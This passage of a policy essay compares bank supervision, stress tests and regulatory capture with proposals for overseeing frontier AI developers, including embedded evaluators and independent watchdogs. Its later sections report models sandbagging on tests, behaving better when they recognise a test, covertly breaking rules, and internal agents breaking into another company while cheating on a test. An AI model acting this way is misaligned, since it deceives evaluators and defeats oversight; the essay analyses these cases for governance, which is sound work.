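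Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tested the idea more directly in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using regulators' published CVs. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they traded leniency for jobs. This suggests that banks hire former regulators because they understand the rules, which gives regulators a reason to learn their job well but also to keep the rules complicated. The study also found, worryingly, that regulators left in greater numbers during booms, when banks take on more risk, and that better-educated regulators stayed for less time.

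Evidence from other agencies is mixed. In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined law firms defending the people and companies it pursued had generally been tougher in court. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Bank supervisors may find it harder to trade favours for jobs, because several officials must agree on a large bank's rating, whereas a patent examiner can do a firm a clear favour alone.

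Central bankers' careers also seem to affect interest rates. Those who come from finance tend to prefer higher rates, and Christopher Adolph argued in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) that officials try to please future employers. People from finance may instead have disliked inflation before they joined the central bank. Either way, their views matter more at an independent central bank, because no minister can overrule them.

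### Rotation, waiting periods and second reviews

Rotating supervisors can prevent them from growing too close to a bank, but the results depend on who replaces them. In the 1990s, US law made state and federal examiners take turns overseeing banks instead of doing so jointly, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient. Moving individual examiners between banks avoids that problem, but the new examiners know less about the bank. Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisory team took over in 2021 and did not issue its first ratings until August 2022.

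A cooling-off period makes officials wait before joining a firm they oversaw. US law sets this wait at one year for senior bank examiners. Suppose that favouring a bank raises an examiner's chance of a job there by ten percentage points, and that for ten years the job would pay $100,000 a year more than the examiner would otherwise earn. The favour is then worth $100,000 to the examiner on average, and losing the first year reduces that only to $90,000. A much longer ban would deter more favours, but also skilled people from becoming examiners.

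Second reviews look more promising. In May 2021 the regular team rated Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity as strong. Specialists from across the Fed began examining it that August and found flaws in every area they checked, including failures to meet guidance that applies to banks of all sizes. But staff in Washington also graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision each year, and from 2019 they always called it effective or strong. Some of them had helped make the decisions they were grading. A second reviewer should therefore come from outside the team and be able to add findings, but the team's own findings should not need the reviewer's approval, since waiting for more people to agree was part of the problem.

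Trading bans deal with a simpler conflict. In 2021 the public learned that Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, who ran the Dallas and Boston Feds, had traded actively in 2020 while the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Kaplan had made share trades worth more than $1 million each. Both men left that autumn, though Rosengren cited his health. The Fed's vice chair, Richard Clarida, resigned in January 2022 after questions about his trades. The Fed's inspector general later found that Kaplan and Rosengren had broken no laws or rules but had created an appearance of a conflict of interest, which suggests the rules were too loose.

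Since 2022 the Fed has barred senior officials from buying individual shares and required them to give 45 days' notice of most trades and hold investments for at least a year. Documents released in November 2025 showed that Adriana Kugler, a governor who had resigned that August, had reported trades that broke these rules. The rules did not prevent the breach, but their clarity made it easy to identify. They do little about capture by banks, because Fed staff already could not own bank shares, and a trading ban does not stop officials from hoping for a job at a bank.

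### The cuts of 2025–26

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told staff that she planned to shrink the supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. If the division's workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have about 43% more to do. Under new principles, examiners were also to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents.

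Supporters of the changes can cite the misdirected findings at Silicon Valley Bank. Critics, including Barr, who remained a governor, warned that the changes would make supervisors slower to act. Narrowing the focus is sensible, but asking for stronger evidence of financial harm is riskier. Bad governance was visible at Silicon Valley Bank long before losses were, and its supervisors failed largely because they waited for proof. After the bank failed, Barr proposed requiring badly run banks to hold more capital until they fixed their controls, which would protect depositors while the evidence was still incomplete.

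The Fed also relaxed its rating system in November 2025. A large bank with a deficient grade in one of three areas can now count as "well managed", a status it needs for some acquisitions. Silicon Valley Bank would have qualified with its August 2022 grades, which were deficient only for governance.

Bowman's own views and political direction explain these changes at least as well as capture does. She had argued publicly for lighter supervision for years, and the president chose her and the Senate confirmed her. Capture is plausible because banks had lobbied for many of the changes and Bowman is a former community banker. Cooling-off periods and trading bans would not have prevented them, so anyone who thinks the changes are dangerous would have to persuade Congress or the next president.

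## Bank stress tests and confidential supervision as a template for AI

Supervisors often act too late if they wait for a bank to lose money, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. A stress test lets them act sooner by estimating whether a bank would stay solvent in a severe scenario they set. A poor result has consequences even if the bank is profitable today. Supervisors publish these results but keep most of their other findings secret. Both practices have counterparts in the testing of frontier AI.

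### How a stress test works

Suppose a bank has $600 billion of loans and $60 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators count safer assets at less than their full value, and by that measure the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio is 60/500, or 12%.

1. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario. In its 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third.
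2. Its models estimate the losses. If borrowers default on 10% of the loans and the bank recovers 40% of that money, it loses 600 × 10% × 60%, or $36 billion.
3. The Fed projects the bank's capital. If the bank earns $21 billion over the same period, its capital falls by $15 billion to $45 billion, and its ratio falls to 9%.
4. The Fed compares this with the legal minimum of 4.5%. The bank passes.
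5. The result determines how much capital the bank must hold in normal times.

Since 2020, the last step has used a buffer on top of the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, and can't be less than 2.5%. Here the ratio falls by 3 points and planned dividends are 0.4% of risk-weighted assets, so the buffer is 3.4%. The bank must therefore hold capital equal to 7.9% of risk-weighted assets, or $39.5 billion, and the largest banks must hold more.

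When a bank uses part of its capital buffer, limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically, without examiners first having to convince their colleagues. The limits tighten as the bank uses more of the buffer.

### The test of 2009

American regulators first ran such a test on a large scale in early 2009, when investors did not know which banks were solvent. It covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The harsher of two scenarios had house prices falling by 22% in 2009 and unemployment averaging 10.3% in 2010. Each bank had to finish 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets and a broader measure of capital of at least 6%.

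The results, published bank by bank that May, projected losses of about $600 billion over two years in the harsher scenario. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital. Their total shortfall was $185 billion, but they had already covered much of it by selling assets and raising money, leaving $75 billion. They had six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not get privately. Nearly all of them raised enough without the Treasury's help.

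Critics thought the scenario was too mild, and unemployment in 2009 was higher than it assumed. The test still calmed investors. In a 2010 New York Fed study, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much.

Europe's test in 2010 had no comparable promise of public money behind it. Only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, and within four months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A test reassures people only if they believe that a bank could fail it and that someone could then fix the problem.

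### What supervisors keep secret

Examiners also work inside the largest banks all year. They read internal reports, question managers, rate the bank and send it written findings with deadlines. The ratings, findings and related correspondence are confidential supervisory information, which under the Fed's rules belongs to the Fed even when it is in the bank's files. A bank may share it with its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, but not with investors or journalists. Outsiders usually learn of a problem only once it is serious enough for a formal enforcement order, which is normally public.

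Regulators enforce the secrecy. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay New York State $50 million after an employee who had worked at the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there.

The usual defence of confidential supervision is that secrecy encourages candour and prevents runs. Examiners can already demand almost any document, so candour matters mainly for opinions that nobody has written down, such as a risk manager's doubts about the boss. Preventing runs is the stronger reason. Depositors who read that examiners have downgraded a bank may withdraw their money even if the problem is fixable, and the withdrawals can cause the bank to fail.

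But secrecy also hides failures by supervisors. The public learned about the unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after it collapsed, too late to press the Fed to act on them. Publishing findings after a few years, as the Fed does with its transcripts of interest rate meetings, would expose timid supervision with much less risk of a bank run. Delayed publication would not help depositors choose a bank, but few of them could interpret an examiner's findings.

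### Should banks see the test in advance?

The Fed publishes the results of its stress tests but has kept many details of its models confidential. Banks argued that a secret formula should not determine a legal requirement, and that their capital buffers changed unpredictably from year to year. Their trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to invite comments on them and on each year's scenario. Governor Michael Barr dissented, arguing that the changes would weaken the test. In February 2026 the board kept existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the comments. The Congressional Research Service lists capital relief for the largest banks among several changes that have eased regulation under the Fed's current vice chair for supervision.

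The danger is that banks would adjust to the model without becoming safer. Suppose two kinds of loan would lose 6% in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts only 4% for one of them. The bank in the example could move $100 billion from the other kind into that one and cut its projected losses by $2 billion. Its buffer would fall by 0.4 points, but its real risk would not change.

Banks already adjust to stress tests where they can. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found in 2020 that tested banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter from which the test started and let them fall again afterwards. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a more worrying case. Their regulator had to publish its stress test in full as a formal rule, and then left the model unchanged for years while mortgage lending changed. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took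 them over in September 2008. In 2015, Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen blamed the test's failure on the outdated model and a scenario that was too mild.

The banks' complaint about unexplained requirements is fair, but the Fed could address much of it by publishing each model after using it and changing some of the models every year. Requiring public comment before every change would make the models harder to keep up to date.

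### From capital ratios to dangerous capabilities

AI developers run tests with a similar structure.

| Step | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A recession with 10% unemployment | A novice asks for help making a pathogen, or an AI agent tries to break out of its test environment |
| Estimate | Models of loan losses | Evaluations of what the AI model can do and how it behaves |
| Threshold | A minimum capital ratio | A level of capability that the developer named in advance |
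| Consequence | More capital, or limits on dividends | Stronger safeguards, or a delayed release |
| Who enforces it | The Federal Reserve | Mostly the developer |

The estimates are less reliable for AI because nobody has records of AI catastrophes comparable to banks' records of loan defaults from several recessions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Evaluating agents that act by themselves, or several agents together, adds sources of error.

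The consequence is also weaker, because delaying a model's release doesn't protect the public from what it does inside the company, where developers use their newest models first. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An equivalent of the dividend limit would therefore have to restrict what a model may do inside the company, well before anyone decides whether to sell it.

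The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, is the closest thing to an official tester. Developers give it access to models, often before release, and it looks for dangerous skills and tries to defeat the safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release, so it can carry out the first two steps of a stress test but cannot enforce the last.

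### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI developer with continuing access to its models and staff. They can follow a model through training and see how the company makes decisions, whereas ordinary outside testers get a nearly finished model for a short time.

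On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems a minimum requirement, since a firm that has other business with Anthropic might lose far more than the evaluation contract if it criticised the company.

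Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced more generous terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR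 may dispute in public. Newer evaluators have less access and need permission to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, objected to this comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right that six people cannot read everything, but they can still find serious problems if they choose what to check, provided that nobody assumes they have approved what they did not check.

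OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

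These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo has six people there for four months. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors contacted by employees who are not on an approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and none of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

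Restrictions on conversations with evaluators reduce the candour that is supposed to justify confidential supervision. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. US law protects bank employees who report possible violations to a regulator, but evaluators from a private nonprofit cannot offer that protection.

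### Who controls the secrets

METR's work at Anthropic shows what privileged access can reveal. Earlier in 2026, under an arrangement separate from the embedded programme, Anthropic let METR read a private version of its August risk report, see other internal data and interview researchers. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were defensible, but readers of the public one could not tell how close the figure was to two.

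METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it. By contrast, a bank whose capital falls below its required level loses some of its freedom to pay dividends, whether or not it agrees with the Fed.

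Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

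That may be a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it differs from the reason in banking, where depositors might run. An AI developer has no depositors. In banking, the supervisor also owns the findings and forbids the bank to publish them, while here the company decides what the evaluator must leave out. If a public official could read the unredacted report, rivals would learn nothing and someone besides the company could judge whether each redaction was justified.

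### A capital rule for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a fuller system based on the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across many institutions. The system covers models that companies use internally and has two layers.

The first layer is meant to ensure that someone acts on findings. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities or security breaches to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a specialist group with a prepared plan, such as cutting a model's network access. It would also look for patterns across companies, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards at two of them.

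The second layer sets buffers using three measures. The main one estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the number of calculations used to train the model. A is how autonomously the model can act, and R is how many systems and users it can reach. Both are scored from 0 to 1 against the most extreme system in the industry. The other measures are hours of expert testing, which count for less if the testers are employees or have limited access, and a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

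Mehta uses a hypothetical Model X with C of 3 × 10²⁶, A of 0.70 and R of 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, the rule uses the top of the ranges for A and R, 0.85 and 0.25, which roughly doubles the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵.

| Measure | Model X | Requirement for the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Applies from 5 × 10²⁵ |
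| Weighted testing hours | 588, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 |
| Consistency of safe behaviour | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Model X would lose some network access and its ability to write to the company's software pipeline, and the company could not give it new users or tools until independent evaluators had examined it.

Setting tighter limits for more secretive developers is the best idea in the proposal, since a developer could loosen its limits by disclosing more. But the measures have problems. If a rival launched a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score would halve and its compute at risk would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X would leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer, just when the industry was moving fastest. Mehta would tighten all buffers during such a surge, which might compensate, but scoring autonomy on a fixed scale would be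 simpler.

The testing requirement is also easy to meet with a company's own testers. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, and each hour by the company's own testers counts as 0.3, so eight employees could make up the shortfall with about 1,370 hours of testing in just over a month. A separate minimum for independent testing would prevent this. Mehta expects companies to game the measures and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits, modelled on rules that limit how far banks can lower their requirements with their own models.

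A more basic objection is that each of these buffers, unlike capital, protects against only some kinds of harm. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whether the cause is bad mortgages, fraud or a war, so regulators do not have to predict which will happen. Cutting a model's network access does nothing about a user who asks it for help with a pathogen. Mehta accepts that the measures are rough estimates and could give false assurance.

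The best reply is to treat an AI buffer as a margin for error. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on a test of hacking skill. The test may understate the model's skill by 10 points, and models improve by 5 points a month, or 15 points between quarterly tests. The company should then tighten its safeguards at a score of 55 (80 − 10 − 15). This margin covers mistakes and delay, as a capital buffer does, but only for dangers that someone thought to test for.

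### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes behave differently because they are being tested, unlike the loans in a bank stress test, though bankers may tidy up their books beforehand. In 2024 researchers at Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of a set of multiplication problems right when it had reason to do well, but 34% after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. A capability threshold creates the same incentive to score low, because a high score leads to restrictions.

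Models can also behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators would see violations in only 0.2% of tests, and the model would meet a limit of 1%. In a 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, training against deception cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to reason that it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

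Embedded evaluators offer a partial answer because they can look at evidence other than tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether subversion happens during real work inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's study of the models' internals may also help. None of this proves that a model is safe, since a model may also suspect that its developers monitor its everyday work. Still, to hide a problem from all these checks, a model would have to behave well almost everywhere.

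All of this evidence comes from the developer. Banks also supply the data for their own supervision, and Silicon Valley Bank made its risk look smaller by changing an assumption. But the law requires banks to give examiners access to their records, and examiners can punish them for false reports. If a developer refuses an AI evaluator's request, the evaluator can at most say so in public.

Mehta's rule for partial disclosure suggests a stronger response, in which evaluators would assume a bad result for anything they could not check. A company that kept its internal messages private would then face tighter limits on its models until it disclosed the messages. Developers are unlikely to agree to this voluntarily, so the evaluators would need legal authority.

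## Proposed independent overseers for frontier AI

Only a government can give outside evaluators legal authority over an AI developer. Evaluators with that authority will need protection from the developer, and probably from the government too. Politicians, companies and academics proposed several such overseers in 2026, but modeled very few of them on a central bank.

The American radio programme Marketplace raised the idea in *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023). The attraction was that central banks share expertise, so they see a crisis in similar ways and respond consistently. This supports cooperation between regulators more than it supports independence.

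Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, came closer to the central bank model in a September 2026 article carried by Al Bayan. He wants an AI supervision office modelled on the way the Fed and two other US agencies supervise banks. Its examiners would work inside each frontier developer and move to another company after three years. In a stress test, a company's staff would face an unfamiliar scenario in which a system threatened power grids or payments, and would have to show that they could override it or shut it down. The plan has no equivalent of the Fed's role in setting interest rates.

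### Five overseers compared

The table covers two existing bodies, one promise and two proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission. In a White House accord of September 2026, six American companies promised to use outside auditors. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), which regulates American brokerage firms. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) sketches a federal commission.

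| | CAISI | EU AI Office | Accord auditors | Thomas's watchdog | Sunstein's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test models and develop standards | Enforce EU rules on general-purpose AI | Check that a company's controls work | Write and enforce rules against catastrophic risk | Make rules and report on AI risks |
| Appointment | Commerce Department | European Commission | The company | Developers elect a minority, and the board chooses the rest | Presumably the president |
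| Removal | No special protection | Ordinary EU staff rules | The company | Only by the board itself | At will, unless the president promises otherwise |
| Funding | Congress | EU budget | The company | Levy on computing providers | Perhaps AI companies |
| Access | What developers agree to | Can demand information and test models | What the company allows | Audits from training to use, including internal models | Can investigate and demand reports |
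| Disclosure | Publishes some evaluations | Must protect trade secrets | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Left open | First report might have public and classified versions |
| Power to stop a developer | None | Can have a model withdrawn from the EU market | None | Can fail a model before deployment | Emergency orders, perhaps licences |

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) says the government dismantled and repurposed the institute in less than two years, and cites this as evidence that bodies inside government are politically fragile.

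CAISI cannot stop a developer, but other officials in the same department can. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that both companies thought the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, which give outsiders little way to judge whether it acted for good reasons.

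The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the existing bodies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. No American president can dismiss the office's staff, but they are ordinary Commission officials, and the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The office lacks the treaty protection from instructions that the European Central Bank has. It also has little power over a model that a company uses only internally in California.

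### The White House accord

Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page AI Responsibility Accord with President Trump on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The companies joined voluntarily, and the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

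On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal policy. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and nothing the White House had released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has pointed to how the SEC and the Fed developed risk models with the financial industry. That is a precedent for consulting companies, but it offers little guidance on who should decide when they disagree with the regulator.

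The force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Until then, the accord depends on the companies' willingness to keep it.

### What *Slaughter* means for a federal regulator

Sunstein thinks there is a good argument for a commission of about five members whom the president could not dismiss over policy. He thinks Congress is unlikely to create one, though he does not rule it out. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission because the agency enforces laws against private companies. An AI commission that fined developers would do the same kind of work, so its members would probably have no protection either.

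Congress could try to avoid this problem by giving the job to the Fed, whose governors keep their protection. But in *Trump v. Cook* the majority declined to endorse new Fed powers remote from monetary policy, so a developer that the Fed punished could challenge that protection in court. Congress should not risk the independence of monetary policy for an AI regulator of doubtful legality. The Fed can still examine how banks use AI as part of supervising them.

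Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to remove commissioners without cause. Courts would not enforce the promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing. The promise would help most under a president who was unlikely to abuse the removal power anyway, and it would not carry over to the next president.

Some proposals would not make the regulator independent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a cabinet-level regulator and a pause in advanced AI development until that regulator has written safety rules. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a hostile commentary, objects that such an agency could become politicised. This is a serious objection whichever party is in power, because an official whom the president could fire at will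 would decide which companies could release their models. But if the models are dangerous enough, a regulator that a president can pressure may still be better than none.

### The Finra plan

Finra is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under SEC supervision. The firms must belong to it and pay for it. Thomas proposed a version for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing, up to 30 days before release, to a body whose board had a majority of independent experts. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also slow the industry down if necessary.

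The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it.

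The White House then chose the voluntary accord, and Trump ruled out federal AI regulation. Congress could in principle overrule him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. But if every member voted and every Democrat supported a bill, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

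Thomas's main argument for a private watchdog is that the president could not dismiss its board. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. But courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval, so a federal agency would have to supervise the watchdog. Thomas would build that agency out of CAISI. It would approve the watchdog's rules and budget, hear appeals from developers, and have its own power to punish developers. The president could dismiss the agency's head at any time.

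If the watchdog fails a model made by a company the president favours, the company can appeal and the supervising agency can overturn the decision. If the president wants to punish a company, the agency can act directly, without the board's agreement. The private board therefore gives less protection from the president than its members' terms of office suggest. It does protect the examiners and their findings, and a president who wanted a different result would have to get it through a formal decision that a court could review. Laws in Britain and Canada let ministers overrule their central banks on similar terms, on the public record.

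Two earlier cases expose legal weaknesses in the design. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of a nonprofit board that regulates accountants as government officers, since the SEC appointed them, and struck down some of their protection from dismissal. Thomas's board would mostly choose its own members, which should help, but he suggests that Congress or a committee including the supervising agency choose the first ones. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Finra probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, the watchdog might have to wait for the government before taking its most drastic steps, and the delay would do the most harm in an emergency.

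Industry influence is the other worry. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent himself told a House committee in September that large AI developers must not achieve regulatory capture. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats, as on Finra's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But he would also require each new independent governor to win a majority among the industry governors. On a board of Finra's size, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate by withholding their votes. Over time, the independent majority would consist of people the companies found acceptable. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but he could get them by letting companies comment on candidates rather than veto them.

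His rules on staffing and funding are better. Expert AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, far more than the government normally pays, but a private body could pay it. A levy on companies that sell computing power would cover the cost. If those companies' sales were $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $200 million, enough for 200 engineers. The law would set upper and lower limits on the levy, so neither Congress nor an angry developer could leave the body underfunded.

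The Cato Institute (2026) doubts that private experts and a federal agency would keep to their separate roles. It cites the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which gave stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves and kept the SEC's powers in reserve. In 1975, Congress greatly strengthened the SEC's control over the exchanges' rules. An AI watchdog could also come under greater government control over time, particularly after a serious accident. That might be an improvement for anyone worried mainly about lax oversight.

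### States and auditors

*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal agencies, so it does not stop a state from creating an AI regulator whose members the governor cannot easily dismiss. No state has created one. But Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and in autumn 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

Two California bills proposed different ways to organise private auditing. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have gone further by having the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose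 the least demanding certifier. If one certifier required 1,000 hours of testing and another 200, and both gave the same legal protection, the first would soon have few customers. A state could prevent this by assigning certifiers to developers or by setting the minimum tests itself.

The same problem affects the accord's auditors, since the companies hire them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls. Independent standards would help, because an auditor who checks a company only against its own policy can pass a company whose policy is weak. But someone has to write those standards, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for federal regulation for specifying how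 federal law should displace state law in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend.

Congress may still restrict state regulation of frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new obligations in several of these areas. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill lapses in early January unless Congress passes it by then.

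A federal minimum that states can exceed seems better for now than a federal law that displaces state rules. Companies reasonably object to having to satisfy fifty sets of rules, but no federal regulator is expected soon, so displacing state rules would remove the only binding oversight in the United States.

### Congress, foundations and other countries

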